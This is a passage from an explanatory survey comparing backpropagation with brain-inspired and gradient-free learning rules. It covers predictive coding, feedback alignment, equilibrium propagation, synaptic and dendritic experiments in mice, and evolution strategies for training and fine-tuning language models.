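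A step size of 1 would stop the shrinking, but it usually makes the plain algorithm unstable. In the two-weight example, any step size above 0.4 makes the hidden activity swing back and forth ever more widely. In Rosenbaum's MNIST network, the activity diverged instead of settling at step sizes of 0.5 and 1.

Even in a fully settled network, errors can vanish or explode on the way to the early layers, because they follow the same layer-by-layer rule as the errors in backpropagation. Predictive coding therefore shares backpropagation's problem with depth and has another that backpropagation does not.

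### Ways to reach more layers

Innocenti's method, muPC, rescales the weights according to the size of the network so that activity neither vanishes nor explodes as it passes forward through the layers. It was the first method to stably train predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers. It needed little tuning and reached competitive accuracy on simple classification tasks.

Mohammadi and Ororbia dispute how much of a 100-layer muPC network learns. The network has shortcuts that carry a copy of the signal past the middle layers, so it can classify well even if those layers hardly change. When they tracked the errors in a 64-layer muPC network, the error signal took thousands of steps to reach the early layers. Networks trained by backpropagation use shortcuts too, so the shortcuts aren't a flaw in themselves, but accuracy alone can't show that the error reached all 100 layers.

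Another recent method, ePC, rewrites the settling problem in terms of the errors instead of the activities. This leaves the best solution unchanged but makes it much easier for the network to reach. According to Mohammadi and Ororbia, however, the updates need information from beyond the neighbouring layers. That may not matter on a digital chip, but it removes the main reason for preferring predictive coding as a model of the brain.

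Some methods keep the usual algorithm but strengthen the error signal. One multiplies the errors by larger factors as they travel back, and normalises the activities to keep them stable. Another, DKP-PC, first sends the output error directly to every layer and uses it to change the weights once. This creates errors throughout the network, so a single settling step is then enough. DKP-PC was tested on networks of at most nine layers.

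Mohammadi and Ororbia's own method sends the output error directly to hidden layers at every settling step. Each of these "error highways" adds a term to the change in a layer's activities,

$$\Delta a^{\ell}_{\text{highway}} = -\gamma\,\alpha\,V^{\ell}\varepsilon^{L},$$

where $\varepsilon^{L}$ is the output error, $V^{\ell}$ holds random weights that never change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The signal crosses no layers in between, so depth does not weaken it. The rule for changing the ordinary weights stays the same.

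The tested networks had no shortcuts, so every signal from the input had to pass through every layer. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Both have ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Layers | MNIST: plain | MNIST: highways | MNIST: backpropagation | Fashion: plain | Fashion: highways | Fashion: backpropagation |
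|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% |
| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 42.2% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| 32 | 13.4% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 12.6% | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 12.4% | 82.1% | 85.6% |

The highways make the difference, because the plain networks used the same design and training program. When Mohammadi and Ororbia varied only the strength of the highways in a 64-layer network, accuracy rose from near chance, stayed level over a wide range of strengths, then collapsed when the highways became too strong. Not every layer needs a highway, since a 32-layer network reached 93.9% accuracy with highways to every fifth layer, compared with 95.6% when every layer had one.

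But with highways, the 4-layer network was more accurate than the 128-layer one on both tests, so the experiment shows that deep predictive coding networks can learn, but not that they benefit from depth. Predictive coding slightly outperformed backpropagation on MNIST at 64 and 128 layers because the design handicapped backpropagation, which normally relies on shortcuts in networks this deep. The 128-layer network also needed 384 settling steps per update, which took roughly 250 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation.

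### Prospective configuration

The plain algorithm's departure from the gradient may be useful in itself, as Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights so that this activity will recur.

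In the two-weight example, predictive coding with a learning rate of 1 lowers $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.1. The next time the same input arrives, the hidden unit will output 0.1, the value it had settled on. The network's output falls from 1 to 0.198, close to the target of 0. Backpropagation with the same learning rate overshoots to −2.25, but with a rate of 0.2 it reaches 0.19. Predictive coding therefore tolerates a badly chosen learning rate better in this example, but it doesn't achieve a better result than backpropagation can.

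Settling can also preserve what the network has already learned. Suppose one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs, and every weight is 1. With an input of 1, both outputs are 1. The first output should now be 0, but the second should stay at 1.

- Backpropagation finds no error at the second output, so it leaves that output's weight alone. It lowers the weight into the hidden unit, which both outputs share. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first output falls to 0.64 and the second to 0.80.
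- In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at 2/3. This creates an error at the second output, so the network raises that output's weight to compensate. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first output falls to 0.65 and the second only to 0.93.

Predictive coding makes almost the same progress on the first output as backpropagation, but does about a third as much damage to the second. This could help in continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. It could also help in online learning, where the weights change after each example, so such side effects can't be averaged out over a batch. Innocenti lists faster learning and better performance in both settings among the benefits that Song and colleagues' work suggested.

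Innocenti also reports that researchers have not consistently observed these advantages. Zahid and colleagues doubt that tolerating high learning rates would remain an advantage over backpropagation combined with the methods engineers normally use, such as momentum, which averages recent weight changes to damp overshooting. Plain gradient descent on small batches may also tolerate high rates better than people assume, and they suggest testing this in the online setting. Innocenti describes the main challenge for predictive coding as training networks of more than ten layers on datasets as large as ImageNet. The deepest predictive coding networks have succeeded only on much simpler data, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

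## Whether the brain approximates backpropagation

The brain probably can't carry out backpropagation exactly, but it may not need to. Predictive coding is one of several error-feedback rules that send errors to earlier layers without meeting all of backpropagation's requirements. Most of the others address the weight transport problem, which is the need for backward connections that match the forward ones. Some also work without a separate error signal that changes a neuron's weights but not its activity.

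### Random backward weights

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, proposed a rule called feedback alignment, in which the backward weights are random and never change. For a network with one hidden layer, the updates are

$$\Delta W_0 = \eta\,(B e)\,x^T, \qquad \Delta W = \eta\, e\, h^T.$$

- $x$ is the input, $h$ is the hidden activity, and $e$ is the target minus the output.
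- $W_0$ holds the weights into the hidden layer, and $W$ the weights out of it.
- $B$ holds the random backward weights. Backpropagation uses $W^T$ instead, which is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped.

The signal $Be$ is useful if it points, on average, within 90° of backpropagation's signal $W^T e$. At first the angle is about 90°, because any two unrelated sets of weight changes in a large network are roughly 90° apart, as *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains. The feedback therefore gives almost no guidance at first. The angle then shrinks because $B$ affects $W$ indirectly. $B$ is used to update $W_0$, $W_0$ affects the hidden activity, and the hidden activity is used to update $W$.

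For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, an input of 1, a target of 1, a backward weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The forward weight $w_2$ starts at −1, opposite in sign to the backward weight.

| Updates | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 7 | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Backpropagation would lower $w_1$ at first. Feedback alignment raises it, which makes the output worse for three updates. But a larger $w_1$ increases hidden activity, which makes $w_2$ rise faster. Once $w_2$ is positive, the feedback pushes $w_1$ in the right direction.

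On handwritten digits, Lillicrap and colleagues measured an error of 2.1% for feedback alignment and 2.4% for backpropagation. They also trained a network of randomly firing on-off units in which the forward and error signals ran at the same time, and its error was 1.8%. At least on this easy task, feedback alignment needs neither matching weights nor separate phases.

### Sending back targets

Feedback alignment still needs a pathway that carries errors back without changing the neurons' activity. Target propagation instead sends each layer a target, the activity that would have led to a better output, and the layer changes its weights to bring its activity closer to that target. The network computes these targets with backward connections that learn to invert the forward ones.

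The learned inverse $g$ is never perfect, so the usual version, difference target propagation, corrects for its mistakes:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell + g(\hat{h}_{\ell+1}) - g(h_{\ell+1}).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a layer's activity and $\hat{h}_\ell$ is its target. Suppose a hidden unit at 0.5 produces an output of 1, and the learned inverse multiplies by 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the output is already correct, the uncorrected method still gives the hidden unit a target of 0.4. With the correction, the target is 0.5, so the unit's activity doesn't change. If the output should have been 0, the corrected target is 0.1.

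Both rules failed their first test on ImageNet. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) found that feedback alignment got 93.1% of the images wrong on its first guess, compared with 71.4% for backpropagation. The best version of target propagation got 98.3% wrong, even though the team had looked for network designs that suited it. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong. All three networks had separate weights at each position in the image, as a brain would, which made them harder to train than convolutional networks.

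Target propagation struggles partly because a label contains so little information. Every picture of a dog has the same target at the output, so the inverse tends to give the layer below the same target for all of them, however different they look. Bartunov and colleagues thought it too early to conclude that target propagation couldn't work on ImageNet, because engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation.

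### Backward weights that learn

Later researchers got much better results by making the backward weights resemble the forward ones. Matching only their signs helps a great deal. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018), in *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks*, found that this was enough to compete with backpropagation. In *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), an 18-layer ResNet had an ImageNet error of 37.9% with matching signs and 33.1% with backpropagation. But this leaves open how a brain would keep the signs matched.

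Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, described two ways for backward weights to learn their values. In the first, the weight mirror, a layer of neurons sometimes fires at random. If the connection from one neuron to another is strong, their activities are strongly correlated, so a Hebbian rule can measure the connection without reading it:

$$\Delta B = \eta\, x\, y^T, \qquad \text{which averages } \eta\,\sigma^2\, W^T.$$

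Here $x$ is the random activity, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $y = Wx$ is the response of the next layer. Gradual weight decay removes $B$'s initial random values. Akrout and colleagues suggest that a brain could do this during sleep.

Their other method builds on a 1994 observation by Kolen and Pollack. If a forward and a backward weight change by the same amount at each step, and both also decay by a fraction $\lambda$, the difference between them shrinks by that fraction too. With $\lambda = 0.01$, less than 1% of the difference remains after 500 steps. Each synapse can calculate the shared change locally, because that change depends only on the activity at one end and the error at the other.

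The table gives the ImageNet errors that Akrout and colleagues measured.

| Rule | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Matching signs | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Backpropagation | 30.1% | 22.9% |

The half-point gap between the weight mirror and backpropagation on ResNet-50 is no larger than the standard error of the weight mirror's score, so weight transport isn't a fundamental barrier to learning hard tasks.

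Both methods end with nearly equal weights in the two directions, but Ji-An and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, point out that real cortical connections lack this symmetry. In their alternative, product feedback alignment, the error travels back through an extra group of neurons, crossing fixed random connections $B$ and then adjustable ones $R$. Only the product $RB$ comes to match $W^T$, so no individual pair of synapses has to match.

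On ResNet-18, this method classified 68.46% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69.69% for backpropagation. A variant reached 69.30%, but its fixed connections have to meet an exact mathematical condition (the matrix $B$ must be semi-orthogonal), and it isn't obvious how a brain would achieve that. The method also needs many extra neurons. In the digit experiments, each extra group had ten times as many neurons as the layer that sent it the error.

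### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses the same neurons to carry both activity and errors. The network settles into a stable state, then settles again while a weak signal pushes its output toward the target. The push spreads back through the network as small changes in activity, and the difference between the two settled states determines how each connection changes.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, applied this to predictive coding. They add a small multiple $\beta$ of the ordinary loss $C$ to the summed squared error $F$, which gives a total energy $F_\beta = F + \beta C$. The most accurate version nudges the output both toward the target and away from it:

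$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\left[\frac{\partial F_{\beta}}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial F_{-\beta}}{\partial w}\right],$$

with each term measured after the network settles. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, the exact gradient for $w_1$ is 2. With $\beta = 0.01$, a nudge toward the target gives 1.90, a nudge away gives 2.11, and combining them gives 2.005.

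Kerjan and colleagues trained a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet images. The correct class was missing from its top five predictions 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. This was the first ImageNet-scale result for either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation. Nudging the output gently toward the target seems to have been important, because on small ImageNet images it worked much better than the usual practice of clamping the output near the target.

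These results weaken the argument that brains could not use such learning rules because the rules fail on hard tasks, but they don't show that any brain uses one.

### Where a brain could put the error

In 2020 Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that feedback connections in the cortex change the activity of the neurons they reach, and that the resulting differences in activity drive learning. Equilibrium propagation and target propagation both work roughly this way. The proposal relies on the fact that cortical feedback alters activity, which is an old objection to the idea that the brain approximates backpropagation.

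Other models separate the two signals within a cell, much like the dendritic rule that Lv and colleagues tested. Quanta Magazine describes such models by Konrad Kording and by Blake Richards's group, based on pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex.

The neuron still has to send both signals through one axon. In burst models, the neuron's overall rate of firing events carries the forward signal, and the share of those events that are bursts (several spikes in quick succession) carries the error. A share above the neuron's average strengthens its active synapses and a share below weakens them, so the code can represent negative errors. But if a neuron has five firing events a second and a fifth of them are bursts, it produces only one burst a second, so many similar neurons would be needed to signal an error quickly.

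### Prediction, then outcome

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that no neuron needs to represent an error at all. The cortex first predicts what will happen, then the outcome arrives, and the error is the change in activity between the two. For a synapse between a sending neuron with activity $x$ and a receiving neuron with activity $y$, the rule is

$$\Delta w = x^{+}y^{+} - x^{-}y^{-},$$

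where minus marks the prediction and plus the outcome. Because the neurons excite each other in both directions, a change at the output also changes the activity of neurons several steps earlier. The rule gives the same result if $x$ and $y$ trade places, so the forward and backward synapses between two neurons would change equally, as in the Kolen–Pollack method.

O'Reilly proposes that the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, supplies the two phases. Many weak inputs from higher cortical areas create a prediction there. A few very strong inputs from lower areas burst every 100 to 200 milliseconds and replace the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends both back to the cortex, one after the other.

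A synapse could detect the change by comparing a fast running average of its activity with a slow one. Suppose both averages start at 25 and the activity jumps to 50. With time constants of 50 and 200 milliseconds, the fast average reaches 47 after 100 milliseconds and the slow one only 35, so the difference is positive. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes that respond to calcium, CaMKII and DAPK1, play these roles by competing to strengthen and weaken the synapse.

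This would work without a clock, since the synapse needs no signal marking the phase. But it would also respond the same way to a corrected prediction as to any other change in activity. If activity rose because the eyes had moved to a new object, the same synapses would strengthen.

#### The synapse experiment

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100 milliseconds. At the same time, they injected a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron to match the stimulation rate. After ten repetitions, they tracked the synapses' strength for up to 45 minutes.

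A simple Hebbian rule adds up the product of the two neurons' activities over both halves, while O'Reilly's rule subtracts the first half's product from the second's. In the table, an activity of 1 means 25 pulses a second with the weak current. The last column gives the strength 30 to 35 minutes later relative to the starting strength, with its standard error.

| Pulses a second | Hebbian prediction | O'Reilly's prediction | Measured strength | Cells |
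|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 25 | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 25, then 50 | 5 | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 50, then 50 | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The contrast between rising and falling activity is strong evidence against the simple Hebbian rule, which predicts the same change for both. Multiplying that rule by a reward signal wouldn't explain the contrast, because the reward would affect both cases equally.

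The comparison with steady activity is less certain. Rising activity strengthened synapses by 0.33 more than steady high activity did, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.17. Synapses may also have strengthened a little under steady activity. The receiving neurons often fired less than intended, so the experiment controlled the current they received better than it controlled their spikes.

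A synapse that responds to change is necessary for O'Reilly's account but not sufficient. The experimenters imposed the change, so the result doesn't show that feedback in a living brain produces changes that match an error. The result also comes from the hippocampus, not the neocortex.

O'Reilly goes further and calls his theory the only adequate one available. One of his criteria is that a theory must approximate a learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, and he considers backpropagation the only candidate. This criterion rules out any method that evolution found but engineers haven't.

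### Teaching signals in dendrites

The strongest evidence from living animals comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT. Researchers usually don't know which neurons should become more active for an animal to improve at a task. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the neurons themselves. They used a brain-computer interface to connect two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in layer 5 of a mouse's cortex to a display. The mouse earned a reward when one group became more active and the other less.

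According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the mice learned the task within a week while researchers recorded activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies with a microscope. If learning relied only on a general reward signal such as dopamine, both groups of neurons should have received the same signal. They received opposite signals, as expected if each neuron received its own error. When the researchers inhibited these signals in the dendrites, the mice failed to learn.

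Francioni and co-authors add in their 2026 *Nature* paper that the signs of the signals depended on each neuron's causal role in the task and predicted how its activity would change during learning.

This also counts against the simplest form of feedback alignment. That rule works because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback, but here the experimenters fixed the connection from the neurons to the display. Random feedback would have had the wrong sign for about half the neurons, and it would have stayed wrong. Some part of the mouse's feedback pathway must have learned how each neuron affected the display.

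But other learning methods also use neuron-specific signals. Francioni and colleagues list target propagation and reinforcement learning among them. The chosen neurons also controlled the display directly, so the task didn't require sending an error back through several layers, the problem backpropagation solves. And inhibiting dendrites could disrupt learning in ways other than removing a teaching signal.

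### A search for the backward pass

If the brain sent errors back layer by layer, recordings might show them arriving in higher visual areas before lower ones. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in existing recordings of people viewing thousands of pictures. One set showed where activity occurred in eight people, and another showed when it occurred in four. The researchers gave the same pictures to artificial vision networks, then tested how well each layer's activity and gradients predicted the brain's responses.

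As expected, forward activity in early layers best matched early visual areas and early moments, and forward activity in later layers matched higher areas and later moments. The gradients also predicted brain activity, including some that the forward activity couldn't explain. But gradients from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment, rather than in backpropagation's order, and their arrangement across the cortex tended to be the reverse of what backpropagation implies.

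This is evidence against a separate error signal that passes down the visual areas in sequence. It is weaker evidence against O'Reilly's account, where the error is a change in the same activity that represents the picture, or against accounts where errors are confined to dendrites. The gradients also came from an artificial network's mistakes, which may not resemble a person's, and people looking at pictures may not be learning much.

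### Reward and other alternatives

Some people think the brain doesn't follow a gradient in any form like this. In the personal essay *Brains don't backprop*, fchaubard argues that brains guess and check. In this account, synapses keep a short trace of recent activity, and a burst of dopamine then strengthens those that contributed to a good result. The essay also includes the familiar objections about one-way synapses and stored activities.

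Those objections apply to a literal copy of backpropagation, but not to feedback through other neurons. The harder problem for guess and check, as for random perturbation, is speed. When Lillicrap and colleagues tested a small network, a rule that gave every neuron the same reward learned slowly, while backpropagation and feedback alignment quickly brought the error close to zero. The opposite signals in Francioni's mice are also hard to explain with dopamine alone.

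Reward could still help the brain approximate backpropagation. Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that attention could mark the neurons responsible for an action, and dopamine could then signal to them whether the action went well. His group found that the two signals together give essentially the same equation as backpropagation, and that networks trained this way learn only two to three times more slowly than with backpropagation. If this account is right, a neuron that didn't contribute to the action should not change even when the reward is large.

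Different cells may also learn in different ways. O'Reilly describes a kind of plasticity in which a plateau potential in a dendrite opens a window of several seconds for rapid learning, long enough to connect an action with a delayed result. Researchers have studied it most in the part of the hippocampus that Jang and colleagues used, and recently found something similar in layer 5 of the cortex, the layer Francioni studied. O'Reilly regards it as a special rule for output neurons. If he is right, the dendritic signals in the mice may reflect how the cortex adjusts its outputs rather than how it trains earlier layers.

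Daniel Yamins and his colleagues have suggested a way to compare the candidate learning rules directly. They analysed 1,056 artificial networks that used different rules, and found that they could identify a network's rule from the activity of some of its units over time. The same analysis might work on recordings from a monkey as it learns, but only if the brain's rule resembles one they included.

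## The argument that local rules lose when backpropagation is available

Even if the brain approximates backpropagation, engineers may have no reason to copy how it does so. The argument against brain-like learning rules runs as follows:

1. The aim of training is the lowest error for a given amount of computing and data.
2. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for little extra computing.
3. A rival rule either approximates the gradient or ignores it. If it approximates the gradient, it can at best tie with backpropagation, at extra cost. If it ignores the gradient, it has no good way to assign credit.
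4. Whatever stops brains from using backpropagation doesn't stop a digital computer.

If all four premises were true, brain-like rules would solve a problem that artificial networks don't have. The premises are all close to true for a large language model trained from scratch in a data centre, but they are weaker elsewhere.

### The scaling record

The August 2026 survey by Al Mubasher and Awad gives the best general evidence for the conclusion. Of the 32 pairings of a network design with a learning rule that they sorted, half used exact gradients for the whole network, seven used approximate or indirect gradients, and nine used neither. These counts don't show how common each method is, because they cover only the examples the survey chose. Their stronger evidence is that the largest working networks all learn from gradients or from errors sent back through the network.

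They define a strictly local rule as one that sends no error signal back through the network, whether the backward weights are exact, random or learned. The methods that nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet, such as the weight mirror, therefore don't count as local. The dendritic rule of Lv and colleagues also sends errors back, so it shouldn't count either, although the survey lists it as local.

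Al Mubasher and Awad also say their claim would be overturned if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test, or on a GPT-style language model, with comparable training compute. They found no such result up to June 2026. This criterion is a good measure of what works now, but it is hard for a new rule to meet because today's chips and network designs were developed around backpropagation.

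Local rules sometimes beat backpropagation on small problems. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) compared backpropagation with Mono-Forward, which trains each layer separately. Both methods trained the same fully connected networks on small image collections, with settings tuned for each method. Mono-Forward was consistently more accurate, and on the harder collections it used up to 41% less energy and took up to 34% less time. Spyra attributes the higher accuracy to better performance on unseen images. But fully connected networks are a poor choice for photographs, and backpropagation can train convolutional networks that do much better. If the aim is the lowest error, a fair comparison would use the best network each method can train.

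### The memory that exact gradients need

Backpropagation takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. *EA4LLM* (2025), which proposes training language models by evolutionary methods, estimates that the weights, gradients and optimiser's records together take three to eight times as much memory as the model alone. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so training it would need 42 to 112 gigabytes, plus room for the stored activities.

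fchaubard argues that storing a network's activity at every time step makes backpropagation impractical for the very long sequences that animals handle. Engineers have a partial remedy, which is to store only some of the activities and recompute the rest. For a sequence of a million steps, a program could save the network's state at every thousandth step, then rerun one stretch of 1,000 steps at a time during the backward pass. It would hold about 2,000 states at once instead of a million. The price is one extra forward pass, or about a third more arithmetic.

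A machine that has to learn from a stream with no end can't use backpropagation directly, because the backward pass starts from the end of the sequence. Engineers usually cut the stream into pieces, and the network then gets no gradient for any effect that spans two pieces.

A method called e-prop avoids the backward pass through time. Each connection keeps a trace, a fading record of how it recently affected the neuron it feeds. When a learning signal arrives from the output, the connection changes by

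$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta \sum_t L_j^t\, e_{ji}^t,$$

where $e_{ji}^t$ is the trace at time $t$ and $L_j^t$ is the signal sent to neuron $j$. The network can add up this sum as it goes, so the storage doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, networks trained with e-prop learned to recognise speech sounds and to play two Atari games, but did not quite match backpropagation through time. The rule isn't strictly local, because each neuron receives its own signal from the output.

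### Evolution strategies

The rivals that have grown fastest since 2025 estimate the gradient with no backward pass at all. Evolution strategies are a large-scale form of the weight perturbation described earlier. The program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies. It then moves the weights toward the noise that scored well:

$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i E_i.$$

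Here $N$ is the number of copies, $E_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $f_i$ is its score, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The network only runs forward, so the program stores no gradients or activities. It can recreate the noise from a random seed instead of storing it.

The estimate is noisy, as it is with any weight perturbation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate its average squared error for a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The error is about $(mn+1)/N$ times the squared length of the gradient, where $N$ is the number of random directions, each tried both forward and backward. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, bringing the error down to the size of the gradient itself takes nearly 17 million directions.

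Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it practical to try very many directions. Normally each copy needs a noise matrix as large as $W$, and moving all those numbers through memory is slow. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise from two random vectors $a$ and $b$, so that a copy with input $x$ computes

$$(W + \sigma\, a b^T)\,x = Wx + \sigma\, a\,(b^T x),$$

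where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The chip can multiply the inputs of all the copies by $W$ in one efficient operation, then add a cheap correction for each copy. For the matrix above, a copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. Kaya and Hashemi found that the shortcut raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098% at that size.

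#### Training from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per update, reached 3.58. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer also used plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive methods engineers normally use, so 3.58 was easy to beat. Large language models score below 1 bit per byte on ordinary text.

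This disadvantage grows with model size. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that each trial also takes more computing in a larger model. With ten times as many weights, an equally accurate update therefore takes 100 times as much computing, compared with ten times for backpropagation.

Splitting the model into experts that learn separately from different parts of the text keeps noise in one expert from affecting another's score. Two experts with 8.44 million weights in total reached 2.5 bits per byte in about 150 GPU-hours. A single network reached 2.9 to 3.0, even with 16 times as many trials per update. However, the experts can't learn shared features together. The whole model is also small, with about one-fifteenth as many weights as the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

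#### Fine-tuning

Evolution strategies work much better for adjusting a network that backpropagation has already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per update. The models did the Countdown task, which is to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each question, scores each against the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 60.5% of the problems after fine-tuning with evolution strategies and 32.5% after GRPO.

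In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this advantage. The table gives both groups' accuracy on Countdown for the two models both tested, using the better of Qiu's two GRPO results.

| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
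| Llama, 1 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better in the second study, so a weak baseline probably accounted for much of the original advantage over it. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points.

Evolution strategies can still outperform backpropagation when memory is limited. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent language model on Countdown using EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, and GRPO, which uses backpropagation. Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%, partly because EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a GPU and GRPO only 64. They also used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-weight model that GRPO needed too much memory to train, raising its score on a 2024 mathematics competition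 from 13% to 30%. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved efficiency by removing the need to test each direction twice. Their method did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons at equal time.

Evolution strategies suit fine-tuning partly because backpropagation cannot compute an exact gradient of the reward. The reward arrives only after a complete answer, and choosing a word at random is not differentiable, so GRPO also has to estimate the gradient from a few random trials. When a model learns from ordinary text, by contrast, every word supplies a target, and the gradient for those words is exact. A trained network may also need to change in only a few directions to learn a new task, in which case most of the noise that evolution strategies add to the weights has little effect on the score.

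### Learning without forgetting

Noise that doesn't harm performance on a new task can still damage old abilities. Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that, with 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part of each update is about 7,000 times as long as the useful part. Abdi and colleagues found that 500 updates with evolution strategies moved the Qwen model's weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. Evolution strategies changed most of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

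They also tracked the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% under evolution strategies. It kept falling after the Countdown score levelled off at around 200 updates, as one would expect if noise kept building up. The experiment measured only one ability the model already had, and a larger population would have reduced the noise.

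Minimizing error on one task is a poor goal for a robot or an assistant that has to keep learning while in use. fchaubard points out that people who practise multiplication don't get worse at addition, and considers forgetting a weakness of backpropagation. But in this experiment, the method without backpropagation forgot more. Predictive coding may protect old knowledge better, although researchers haven't seen that benefit consistently. Forgetting is a good reason to look for other learning rules, but dropping backpropagation doesn't solve it.

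### Whether the gradient is the best direction

The gradient shows which tiny change lowers the loss fastest, but training takes finite steps. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ and both weights start at 1. The gradient is (100, 1), so gradient descent changes $a$ 100 times as much as $b$, although both weights are equally far from their best value of 0. A learning rate above 0.02 makes $a$ overshoot 0 by more each step, while a rate below 0.02 shrinks $b$ by less than 2% per step. Dividing each part of the gradient by its curvature (100 for $a$ and 1 for $b$) would reach the minimum in one step.

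The best update to a weight is often not its gradient, and engineers already use this idea. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. But the usual way to find a better update still starts with computing the gradient by backpropagation.

fchaubard makes a more radical objection, that the exact gradient is too fine-grained, like measuring a coastline with a ruler. Take the loss $w^2 + 0.1\sin(100w)$, a smooth valley with small ripples. Its slope is 10.6 at $w = 1$ and −5.8 at $w = 1.03$, although the valley itself has a slope of about 2 at both points. Evolution strategies score the network at many nearby points, which averages out the ripples. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, they vanish almost completely and the slope of the valley remains.

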